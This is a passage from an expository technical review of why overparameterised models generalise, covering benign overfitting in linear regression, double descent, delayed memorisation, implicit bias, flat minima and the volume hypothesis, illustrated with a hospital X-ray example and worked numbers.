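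They also propose a better horizontal axis, the effective number of parameters. All three methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number is the sum of the squared weights for each test input, multiplied by the number of training cases, n, and averaged over the test inputs. If a model averages the labels of the k most similar training cases, each weight is 1/k, the squares add up to 1/k, and the effective number is n/k. With 10,000 training cases, copying the single nearest label uses 10,000 effective parameters, while averaging ten uses 1,000. Averaging more trees spreads the weights in a similar way, so the effective number falls while the raw count rises. When test error is plotted against the effective number, all three double descent curves become U-shaped.

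The result weakens the claim that double descent overturns classical statistics and strengthens the case against measuring complexity by raw parameter count. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, which they call a natural next question. Only the width changed in the ResNet experiments, so there is no obvious switch, but the switch in linear regression wasn't obvious either.

Wilson also argues that double descent is not special to neural networks, and reproduces it in a linear model with random features. He reports that effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in which the training loss curves strongly, tracks the second descent in both that model and a ResNet. Curth and colleagues dispute this choice of complexity measure, arguing that measures of this type do not fall in linear regression once parameters outnumber examples, and so cannot explain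 the descent there.

### Learning first and memorising later

If a large network learns useful patterns long before it memorises its training set, its capacity to memorise may do no harm in practice. Montanari and Urbani analysed this possibility mathematically in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025). In their main example, each label depends on a single hidden direction in the data, plus noise. The network has m hidden units, and the number of training examples grows in proportion to m, so the ratio of examples to parameters stays fixed.

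When the output weights start small, training goes through three phases. First, the network learns the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together. Test error then stays roughly constant for a long time, and the gap between training and test error remains small. After a time of order m, the network begins to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero, test error rises, and the network loses what it had learned about the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

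Overfitting is delayed because the output weights grow slowly, and the network cannot fit noise until their average size is on the order of √m. Larger networks therefore overfit later. Montanari and Urbani prove that at training time t, the gap between test and training error is at most a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m, where a₀ limits the starting size of the output weights and a₁ limits their rate of growth. The gap is therefore small as long as t is well below the fourth root of m. The rest of this account relies on an approximation from statistical physics, which closely matched simulations of real two-layer networks. If the output weights start large, the network can fit the noise early and generalise poorly.

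In this theory, the best time to stop training is at the end of the first phase, before the network fits its training data. This differs from the ResNet runs in which test error fell a second time, to below its first minimum. The theory covers two-layer networks and simple artificial data, so it doesn't rule out a second fall in test error in deeper networks.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found a similar separation in image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

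A network with 4 million parameters began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs it was trained on. Memorisation began after roughly 300 steps per training photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 1.2 million for 4,000. More data therefore lengthened the period in which the model produced good, original images. The delay remained when every training step used the whole dataset, so seeing each photograph less often does not fully explain it.

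Among networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, the wider ones learned and memorised sooner by the same proportion. All three therefore needed roughly the same number of photographs to open a window between learning and memorising. Bonnaire and colleagues caution that they tested only this range of sizes. In Montanari and Urbani's theory, by contrast, wider networks memorise later. The two findings are compatible because the number of training examples grows with network width in the theory, while the face experiments compared widths on the same number of photographs.

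To compare learning with memorising, Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime, and timed how long each took to answer unseen problems correctly. They also timed how long the same networks took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Memorisation slowed sharply as the data filled more of a network's capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs to memorise data that take up a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 for data that take up half.

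Some small transformers could have memorised the whole training set but generalised without doing so first, because learning the rule was faster. Larger ones memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. The size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule was correlated with the size at which grokking became consistent, though with a systematic offset. Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that networks of any size would fail to grok consistently for primes above about 168. When they tested the primes 197 and 199, networks of every size they tried failed to grok in at least one of ten runs.

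## Linear regression theory: when fitting the noise does no harm

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which a model can fit noisy data exactly and mathematicians can calculate how much harm this does. Suppose the hospital wants to predict a number, such as lung capacity, from measurements on an X-ray. A linear model multiplies each measurement, or feature, by a coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients are the parameters, so a model with p features has p parameters. If p is smaller than the number of training patients, n, usually no set of coefficients fits every patient exactly. If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets do, and the predictions for new patients depend on which one the method picks.

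### The smallest exact fit

Suppose a single patient has feature values 2 and 1 and a measured result of 5. Any coefficients that satisfy 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 fit this patient perfectly, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1), whose sums of squares are 6.25, 25 and 5. No exact fit has a smaller sum of squares than (2, 1), so (2, 1) is the minimum-norm solution. The norm is the square root of the sum of squares, which is the length of an arrow drawn from the origin to the point (θ₁, θ₂).

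For n patients, let X be the table of feature values, with one row per patient, and y the list of results. When no patient's row is a combination of the others, the minimum-norm solution is

$$\hat\theta = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$$

Multiplying the formula by X gives y, so the solution fits every patient exactly. The formula also makes θ̂ a weighted sum of the training rows. Any other exact fit equals θ̂ plus some nonzero list v with Xv = 0, so v is perpendicular to every training row and therefore to θ̂. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of θ̂ + v is the squared length of θ̂ plus that of v, so every other exact fit is longer.

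Gradient descent started from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution without a penalty on large coefficients. For squared error, each step is θ ← θ + tXᵀ(y − Xθ), where t is the step size, which adds a weighted sum of training rows to the coefficients. Coefficients that start at zero therefore remain a weighted sum of training rows. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that with a small enough step size the process converges to an exact fit, and that the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of this form.

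In the one-patient example with t = 0.1, gradient descent moves the coefficients from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), then to (1.5, 0.75), and on towards (2, 1), halving the remaining error at each step. The solution it reaches depends on the starting point. From (1, −2), which is perpendicular to the patient's row, it ends at (3, −1), which also fits exactly and whose squared coefficients sum to 10.

### How an exact fit can hide noise

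A feature measured on a larger scale needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm solution relies more on large-scale features. Lavie and colleagues show this with polynomial curves. Low-degree terms have the larger scale in the standard set of polynomials they used, so the minimum-norm fit used low-degree terms to fit most of the data and high-degree terms only for what was left. Once there were many more terms than data points, adding more hardly changed the test error, but the relative scaling of the terms still affected it.

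A rotation can turn correlated features into uncorrelated combinations, or directions. The variance of the data along the i-th direction is λ<sub>i</sub>, the i-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If a model's coefficient along that direction is wrong by e, its squared error on new patients rises by λ<sub>i</sub>e² on average. Mistakes along weak directions, those with small eigenvalues, therefore add little error.

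Suppose each training output is a true linear signal plus random noise of variance σ². The minimum-norm solution is linear in the outputs y, so it is the sum of an exact fit to the signal and an exact fit to the noise, which we can study separately.

Suppose the model has 100 training patients and 10,000 weak directions, each with variance 0.001. A patient's values along those directions form a list with a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The lists of two different patients are almost perpendicular, because their inner product averages zero and is typically about 0.1 in size. The model can therefore fit the noise in one patient's result by adding a small multiple of that patient's list to the coefficients, with little effect on the other patients. For a new patient, the noise in each training result shifts the prediction by about 0.1/10, or 1% of that noise, up or down at random.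 Together, the 100 shifts have a variance of about 100 × 0.01² = 1% of σ², so fitting all the noise barely changes predictions for new patients.

### Effective ranks and the noise cost

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for any list of eigenvalues. They set aside the k strongest directions and defined two effective ranks for the rest:

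$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}$$

r<sub>k</sub> and R<sub>k</sub> are both effective counts of the remaining directions. They equal the actual number when all the variances are the same and are smaller when the variances differ. For two directions with variances 3 and 1, r<sub>k</sub> is 4/3 and R<sub>k</sub> is 16/10. If one direction has nearly all the variance, both are close to 1.

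The split between strong and weak directions comes at k∗, the smallest k for which r<sub>k</sub> is at least a constant times n. Beyond that point, the weak parts of the patients' lists all have similar lengths and are close to perpendicular, as in the example. The noise then adds an expected squared error of order

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

The k∗/n term is the usual error from estimating k∗ coefficients from n noisy results. The n/R term is the error from noise absorbed by the weak directions, which was 100/10,000 = 1% in the example. Bartlett and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on this added error that match up to constant factors. They also proved that if k∗ is not small compared with n, the exact fit adds at least a constant fraction of the noise variance to the error.

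Noise does little harm when there are few strong directions and the noise spreads over far more weak directions than there are training examples. Benign overfitting in linear regression therefore requires overparameterisation, but the raw number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

### Same counts, opposite outcomes

Two imaginary datasets, each with 100 patients and 10,005 features, show that these counts are a poor guide to whether fitting the noise does harm. The theorem does not give numerical values for its constants, so the calculation sets them all to 1.

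In dataset A, five directions have variance 1 and 10,000 have variance 0.001. With no directions set aside, r₀ = (5 + 10)/1 = 15, well below 100. With four set aside, r₄ = 11, and with five, r₅ = 10/0.001 = 10,000, so k∗ = 5. R₅ = 10²/(10,000 × 0.001²), which is also 10,000. The noise cost is 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06 times the noise variance.

In dataset B, the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i². r<sub>k</sub> is roughly k, so it reaches 100 only after about a hundred directions have been set aside. R is then only about 295, because the remaining eigenvalues keep falling, and the next hundred directions have about half of the remaining variance. The added error from fitting the noise is 100/100 + 100/295, or about 1.3 times the noise variance.

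| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Features | 10,005 | 10,005 |
| Eigenvalues | five of 1, then 10,000 of 0.001 | 1/i² |
| k∗ | 5 | 100 |
| Effective rank R of the weak directions | 10,000 | about 295 |
| Noise cost, constants set to 1 | 0.06σ² | 1.3σ² |
| Noise cost from the statistical-physics formula | 0.05σ² | 1.0σ² |

The last row is a check. With k∗ equal to n, dataset B is in the theorem's harmful case, where 1.3 is only a rough indication. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use an approximation from statistical physics that has no unknown constants. Applied to the two lists of eigenvalues, it gives about 0.05 for dataset A and 1.0 for dataset B. This means that fitting the noise raises the test error about 5% above the minimum that noise imposes in dataset A, and to about twice that minimum in dataset B.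 Any rule based on patients per parameter would give the same prediction for both datasets.

Collecting more patients does not always help either. If dataset A grew from 100 to 5,000 patients with the same 10,005 features, the error from fitting noise would rise from 0.05σ² to about 1.0σ² by the same approximation, because the noise from 5,000 patients would be spread over only 10,000 weak directions. This is the linear counterpart of the finding that more data can worsen the test error of a network of fixed size.

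### The signal has to be in strong directions

The weak directions also shrink the model's estimate of the signal. In dataset A, they act on the five strong coefficients like a ridge penalty (a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients) with strength 10, the total variance of the weak directions. The model therefore estimates each strong coefficient at about 100/(100 + 10), or 91%, of its true value. This loses less than 1% of the variance of a signal in the strong directions. The model misses almost all of any signal in the weak directions.

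Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, proved this in general. All of the signal in the weak directions becomes error. The loss from the strong directions grows with the square of the ratio of the weak directions' total variance to n.

So there can be too many weak features. If dataset A had a million of them instead of 10,000, fitting the noise would add less than 0.1% of σ² to the test error. But the effective penalty would rise to 1,000 and shrink the strong coefficients to about 9% of their true values, so the model would miss about 83% of the signal's variance. In one extreme case, all features have equal variance. Hastie and colleagues show that the minimum-norm solution then misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal, which is 99% for 100 patients and 10,005 features. When p exceeds n, fitting the noise adds σ²/(p/n − 1) to the test error, which is only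 about 1% of σ² with 10,005 features but 10σ² with 110. This increase as p approaches n produces the peak that double descent curves show near the interpolation threshold.

Overfitting is benign when the eigenvalues are numerous and even enough that the fitted noise has little effect on predictions, but small enough in total that they don't distort the signal. Bartlett and colleagues found that these conditions are hard to meet together when the list of eigenvalues is fixed and infinite. Among lists of the form 1/(i<sup>α</sup> ln<sup>β</sup>(i + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β greater than 1 are benign. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of features is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Even eigenvalues that fall very quickly are then benign if every feature also has a little independent random variation, as in dataset A.

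Fitting the noise can be harmless without being the best option. Hastie and colleagues found that with equal-variance features, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty always beats the minimum-norm solution. When the signal lies in a few strong directions and the features far outnumber the examples, the best penalty tends to zero, because the weak directions already act as a penalty. Tsigler and Bartlett show that the best penalty can even be negative, which undoes some of the shrinkage from the weak directions.

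Even when the labels have no noise, shrinkage can make a perfect fit to the training data predict poorly. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, studied a deliberately artificial case with one useful direction of variance γ and d useless directions of variance 1. An exact fit predicts well only when n is much larger than d/γ, whereas the best combination of the training examples predicts well once n is much larger than d/γ². With γ = 100 and d = 50,000, these thresholds are 500 and 5 examples. At 500 examples the exact fit has about a quarter of the error of a model that always predicts zero, and the best combination reaches the same error with about 15. Between the two thresholds, any combination of training examples that predicts well must overshoot the training labels so far that its training error is worse than that of always predicting zero. A single pass of stochastic gradient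 descent with a large learning rate finds such a solution.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Bartlett and colleagues study the case where weak directions greatly outnumber examples. Mallinar and colleagues keep the problem fixed, let the number of examples grow without limit, and sort learning methods by their test error in that limit.

| Regime | Test error in regression as data grow | Test error in classification | Examples |
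|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | falls to the lowest possible | falls to the lowest possible | kernel machines with a ridge penalty; averaging a slowly growing number of nearest neighbours |
| Tempered | settles above the lowest possible | settles between the lowest possible and guessing | copying the single nearest neighbour; the Laplace kernel without a penalty |
| Catastrophic | grows without limit | rises to the level of guessing | the Gaussian kernel without a penalty; models at the interpolation threshold |

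The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple example of the tempered regime. With plenty of data, the closest training case has almost the same inputs as the new one, but its label contains its own noise. Copying that label adds an error of σ² however large the training set is.

For kernel machines that fit their data exactly, the harm from fitting noise depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall. If the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i<sup>α</sup> with α above 1, the test error tends to ασ², of which σ² is unavoidable. Dataset B has α = 2, so its extra error from fitting noise would stay near σ² for any number of patients if it had infinitely many eigenvalues. Decay slower than any such power is benign and faster decay is catastrophic, although Mallinar and colleagues proved this only for particular cases and left the general rule open. They also know of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues decay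 slowly enough to be benign in a fixed dimension.

The Laplace kernel's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the dimension of the inputs, so in high dimensions a tempered method can look almost benign. As d grows, the Gaussian kernel also fails only at larger training sets. This may be why Belkin and colleagues found that Gaussian kernel machines predicted well on MNIST after fitting corrupted labels.

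Deep networks trained to a perfect fit appear to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many filters per layer, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. More flipped labels gave more errors on clean test images, and the errors did not disappear as the training set grew. The same happened with all ten classes, and with a small network on a simpler task where the correct answer was the same for every input. In the classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of test error. If X-ray models behaved this way, a hospital with 10% wrong labels could expect about ten extra points of error from a perfect fit, and collecting more X-rays with the same labelling errors would not remove them.

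Stopping training early gave a different result. On house-number photographs showing a 0 or a 1, the test error of networks stopped at their best point approached zero as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. In a simulation with random noise, the network came close to the best possible test error early in training. Its test error rose once its training error fell below the noise level, because training error could then fall further only by fitting noise. The evidence comes from datasets of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

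### The smoothest fit and other norms

Besides taking the minimum-norm solution, one can choose a simple exact fit by taking the smoothest function that passes through every training point. Smoothness can be measured with a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order, so a lower norm means a smoother function. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that this choice is not benign for a range of these norms. When labels are noisy and the input dimension is fixed, any exact fit with a near-minimal norm has an excess error above a positive constant, however many training examples there are.

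The proof first puts an upper bound on the smallest norm of an exact fit by building such a fit from separate bumps, one around each training point. It then shows that many training points are noisy and well separated from the others. A function with near-minimal norm is too smooth to return to the true function immediately after passing through such a point, so it is wrong throughout a neighbourhood of that point. Earlier proofs covered only norms based on squares of the derivatives, or narrower classes of functions.

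The lower bound on the error falls quickly as rougher functions are allowed. For three-dimensional inputs and a norm based on squared derivatives up to the second order, allowing twice the minimal norm divides the bound by 64. This is consistent with the benign methods known for low-dimensional data, which follow the true curve nearly everywhere and reach the noisy points through narrow spikes.

Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Kornowski and colleagues that certain two-layer networks overfit benignly when the input dimension exceeds roughly n² log n, but that the overfitting is only tempered in one dimension. For a training set of 50,000 X-rays, n² log n is about 27 billion, far more than the number of pixels in any X-ray.

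Other researchers kept the linear model but changed the norm. The ℓ<sub>q</sub> norm raises the absolute value of each coefficient to the power q before adding them up, and the usual norm has q = 2. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> norm adds the absolute values, and the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest absolute value. The choice matters because popular optimisers such as Adam can lead to exact fits that minimise a norm other than ℓ<sub>2</sub>.

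*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves that benign overfitting extends to every q above 1, including ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, without assuming normally distributed data. The conditions depend on the norm. For the usual ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm, the total variance of the weak features must be much smaller than n. Dataset A satisfies this, with a total variance of 10 and n = 100. For the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm, the variance of each weak feature times the square of their number must be much smaller than n. In dataset A this product is 0.001 × 10,000² = 100,000, which is 1,000 times n, so the condition fails. The ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm depends only on the largest coefficient, so an exact fit can use thousands of weak features without increasing the norm and gains little by using the five strong ones. Fitting the same data exactly could therefore be safe with one optimiser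 and not with another.

With the ℓ₁ norm, benign overfitting can fail. Barzilai and Shamir show that the excess error can grow like log n when each feature is randomly plus or minus a fixed value. Earlier positive results for ℓ₁ assumed Gaussian data.

Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, independently obtained conditions for benign overfitting for every finite q above 1, under three different assumptions about the data. They also describe an earlier analysis of the case where only one feature matters, in which the error under the ℓ₁ norm fell only as fast as σ²/log n, while the error with q slightly above 1 fell at a rate close to σ²/n. This is counterintuitive because the ℓ₁ norm favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients, which should suit this case. Concentrating the coefficients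 on a few features helps to find the signal but leaves fewer features across which to spread the noise.

### How far the theory applies to networks

All these regression results concern features that stay fixed during training. A very wide network can come close to this, because its parameters barely move from their starting values and its output is then nearly a linear function of them. Even there, Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes that the data have statistically independent components. Tsigler and Bartlett removed that assumption from their main upper bound. Practical networks usually learn their features, so training changes the eigenvalues, and those calculated beforehand may not describe the trained network. Lavie and colleagues note that learned features can adapt to the task, which may reduce the number of examples needed.

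Like the classical theory, these theorems assume independent examples from a single population. A hospital that takes five X-rays of each of 20 patients has 100 images but fewer than 100 independent examples. A new scanner could also change which directions are weak. If new images vary strongly along a direction in which the model fitted noise, that noise adds error to its predictions.

The main theorems concern squared error on numerical outcomes, whereas most medical image classifiers train on the logarithmic loss. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends similar bounds to two-class problems, but only for the ridge regression solution. The choice of loss can also change how harmful overfitting is. Karhadkar and colleagues report a 2023 result by Joshi and colleagues for two-layer networks with one input and the smallest norm that fits noisy data.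 Overfitting in these networks was tempered under absolute error and catastrophic under squared error.

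## Which of the many perfect fits does training choose?

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm, and the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix then determine how much the fitted noise harms predictions. Nobody has a comparable formula for deep networks. Some of their perfect fits predict badly, but training on true labels rarely produces one of these. Researchers call a preference for certain fits "implicit bias" when it isn't written into the loss function, and they disagree about whether the helpful preference comes mainly from the optimiser, the architecture or the data.

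### The widest margin

With the logarithmic loss, no finite set of parameters brings a classifier's training loss to zero. Once a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying all its coefficients by ten makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss further. The coefficients therefore grow without limit during training, but the ratios between them, which fix the boundary between the two classes, settle down. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues showing that, if a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

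Suppose a pneumonia patient has feature values (3, 1), a healthy patient has (−1, −3), and the boundary has to pass through the origin. Coefficients in the ratio 1:0 classify both patients correctly, with the boundary 3 units from the pneumonia patient and 1 from the healthy one. The ratio 1:1 puts both at a distance of 2.8, the widest possible margin. If the coefficients are (10, 0), the losses are about e<sup>−30</sup> for the pneumonia patient and e<sup>−10</sup> for the healthy one, so the healthy patient's loss is almost 500 million times as large. Nearly all of the gradient then comes from the healthy patient, who is closer to the boundary, and each step moves the boundary away from that patient until the two distances are equal.

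A wide margin matters because some classical guarantees depend on the margin instead of the number of features, so they can explain good predictions even when features outnumber examples. Part of the result carries over to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Vardi reports proofs that gradient descent with very small steps drives such a network towards a point that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions are not sufficient, so the margin there may not be the widest, even locally. Networks with skip connections, such as the ResNets in the double descent experiments, are not homogeneous, and Vardi says their implicit bias is not well understood.

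Convergence is also very slow. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log T after T steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. Vardi cites Shamir's proof that a linear classifier reaches a good margin on most of the training examples much earlier, which makes the slow convergence less worrying. More seriously, nobody knows whether the margin guarantees for nonlinear networks are tight enough to explain good predictions from training sets of realistic size. Gradient descent also tends toward wide margins whether the labels are true or random, so this tendency can explain good predictions only together with something about the data that makes a wide margin possible.

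### Large steps, noisy steps and flat minima

A second implicit bias comes from the size of the steps. Near a minimum, the training loss along any one direction is approximately ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the sharpness. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, the factor is −0.5 and the parameters settle. With s = 25, it is −1.5 and they move further away at every step. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the sharpness in the sharpest direction is below 2/η.

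Networks do reach this limit. In experiments that Cohen and colleagues published in 2021, sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, then hovered there while the loss continued to fall unevenly. They called this phase the "edge of stability". Random batches add to the effect. The errors they introduce into each step raise the loss more in a steep valley than in a wide one, which tends to push the parameters out of steep valleys. This noise does not seem to be essential, though, because networks trained on the whole dataset at every step can generalise just as well.

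The usual argument that flat minima generalise is that the loss on new data is roughly the training loss, slightly shifted. A small shift changes the loss little in a wide valley and a great deal in a narrow one. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that the width of the valley depends on how the network is parameterised. For example, a network that multiplies its input by b and then by a fits a single training example with input 1 and target 1 whenever ab = 1. The sharpness at such a pair is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), yet the two networks give the same output for every input. The same rescaling works in any layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged.

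The objection is compatible with training ending at flat points. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). However, flatness alone cannot explain why a function predicts well if flat and sharp points can represent the same function. Researchers have proposed sharpness measures that rescaling does not change, but these have not been reliable predictors of generalisation either.

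Flat networks can also memorise. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) considered n distinct inputs on a sphere of radius 1, with arbitrary labels between −D and D. They proved that a network with one hidden layer of at most n units can fit every label with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. With 50,000 inputs and labels of plus or minus 1, this bound is about 1.00006, so every learning rate below about 2 is compatible with that fit, even if the labels are random.

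### Low norm against low sharpness

If small steps favour a low norm and large steps favour low sharpness, which one is responsible for good predictions? In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) trained networks from identical starting points to the same training loss, changing only the learning rate, which sets the step size. The standard network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They also tested a convolutional network, a ResNet and a transformer for images.

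All of them showed a critical learning rate. Below it, the trained networks had almost the same norm and sharpness whatever the rate. Above it, sharpness fell roughly as 2/η, where η is the learning rate, while the norm rose. The critical rate is 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach, so it depends on the data and the network.

The low-norm networks never had the lowest test error. In one MNIST experiment, test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose on either side. A CIFAR-10 experiment showed a weaker U-shape, and another on the same images with a different loss showed none. So neither bias alone accounts for the results, and the best balance between them varied from task to task.

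Matveev and colleagues explain the conflict with a model small enough to solve by hand. It predicts c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where each coefficient is the square of a trained parameter. Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 1, and the only training patient has features 4 and 1 and a result of 5. Every pair with 4c₁ + c₂ = 5 fits this patient perfectly. The table gives four of these fits. The test error is the average squared error on new patients whose features vary independently with variance 1, excluding unavoidable noise.

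| Perfect fit | c₁ | c₂ | Sum of squared parameters | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest norm | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 80 | 1.06 |
| True coefficients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 68 | 0 |
| Flatter | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 44 | 4.25 |
| Flattest | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 17 |

The fit that uses only the largest feature has the lowest norm, and the fit that uses only the smallest has the lowest sharpness. Learning rates below 0.025 rule out none of the perfect fits, so training from small parameters ends near the lowest norm. A rate of about 0.029 rules out fits sharper than 68, and the true coefficients happen to be the sharpest fit that remains. Higher rates rule them out too. In simulations by Matveev and colleagues, training diverged at many of the higher rates before reaching the worst flat fits, which may be why a U-shape does not always appear.

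The experiments used the whole training set at every step, so they don't show how the trade-off changes with noisy batches. The theory covers only very simple models, but it is enough to refute the claim that either the lowest norm or the lowest sharpness is always best.

### Guess and check

The optimiser may matter less than this suggests. According to the volume hypothesis, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more of parameter space than those that don't. If so, any method that finds a fit, and isn't designed to find a bad one, would probably find one that generalises well.

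A direct test replaces gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a draw fits the training data. This is impractical for large datasets. In a two-class problem, if a random network had an independent 50% chance of classifying each example correctly, it would fit ten examples about once in a thousand draws and thirty about once in a billion. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) summarises two sets of experiments with opposite conclusions. Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in that work. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, because extra width helped only gradient descent.

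Alexander and colleagues looked for a provable answer in a simplified problem called matrix factorisation. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, knowing that the table has low rank, which means that a few underlying patterns generate all of it. A 10 × 10 table of rank one has 100 entries, but 19 numbers determine it. A learner that prefers low rank can therefore fill in the unmeasured entries from relatively few measurements, while one with no preference has no basis for choosing among the tables that fit. The model represents the table as a product of several matrices, which correspond to a network's layers.

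Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices become wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This happens because a product of very wide random matrices has nearly independent entries, so fitting some of them gives almost no information about the others. Earlier work had already proved that gradient descent can do well on such problems, so good predictions here depend on the optimiser. They also proved that guess and check improves with depth until its predictions are perfect, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one.

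The width theorem covers activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh, but not the ReLU. The depth theorem covers only linear networks. So neither settles the dispute about ordinary image classifiers, but they rule out the claim that the architecture always suffices.

### What untrained networks compute

The architecture's contribution is easier to see before any training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and recorded their outputs on a grid of inputs. For networks with two inputs, the result is a picture. They measured the picture's complexity by how much it relied on rapid oscillations, how high a polynomial degree was needed to describe it, and how badly it compressed.

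Almost every random ReLU network produced a simple picture, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. Networks with tanh or sine activations produced much more complex pictures as their weights grew or layers were added, so this simplicity is not a property of neural networks in general. Skip connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, made the pictures simpler for every design, while multiplying internal signals together made them more complex. Increasing the width had no effect on complexity, although it adds parameters faster than any other change.

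The preference seems to survive training, because complexity before training correlated strongly with complexity afterwards. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid oscillations. Gradient descent could train this network, but the result was practically useless for prediction. This is good evidence that gradient descent alone does not guarantee generalisation.

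A preference for simplicity only helps if the task is simple in the same sense. Designs that favour complex functions did better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, and Teney and colleagues think that matching the complexity of the task helps but is hardly sufficient. Their evidence is also about random networks in general, whereas the volume hypothesis is about the rare ones that fit the training data. A design could favour simple functions overall, yet most of its perfect fits could still generalise badly.

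### Why a random perfect fit can work

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study those rare networks. They suppose that a small ReLU network, w units wide and d layers deep, could explain the data, and then pick at random from all the perfect fits of a much larger network, W units wide and D layers deep.

The large network can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways. Roughly speaking, w units in each layer can copy the small network, and the spare units don't affect the copy as long as the weights leading from them into it stay near zero. Each layer has about wW such weights, while most of its W² weights can take any value. The share of all parameter settings that imitate the small network is therefore tiny but not negligible.

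A network that is wrong on a share ε of cases can fit all n training examples only by luck, with probability about e<sup>−εn</sup>. When n is large enough, this probability is much smaller than the share of good imitations, so nearly all perfect fits are good. Madhow and Wang bound the error at order wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With random labels, no small network fits the data, so the guarantee rightly does not apply.

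The bound shows why many parameters need not be harmful, but it is too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. A network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep has about 10 million weights. If a network 10 wide and 3 deep explains the data, wdWD is 300,000. Even ignoring the constants, a hospital with 50,000 X-rays gets a vacuous bound of 6, and it would need 30 million images for a bound of 1%. For a fixed number of images, the bound gets worse as W grows, which fits the finding of Alexander and colleagues that width can ruin guess and check.

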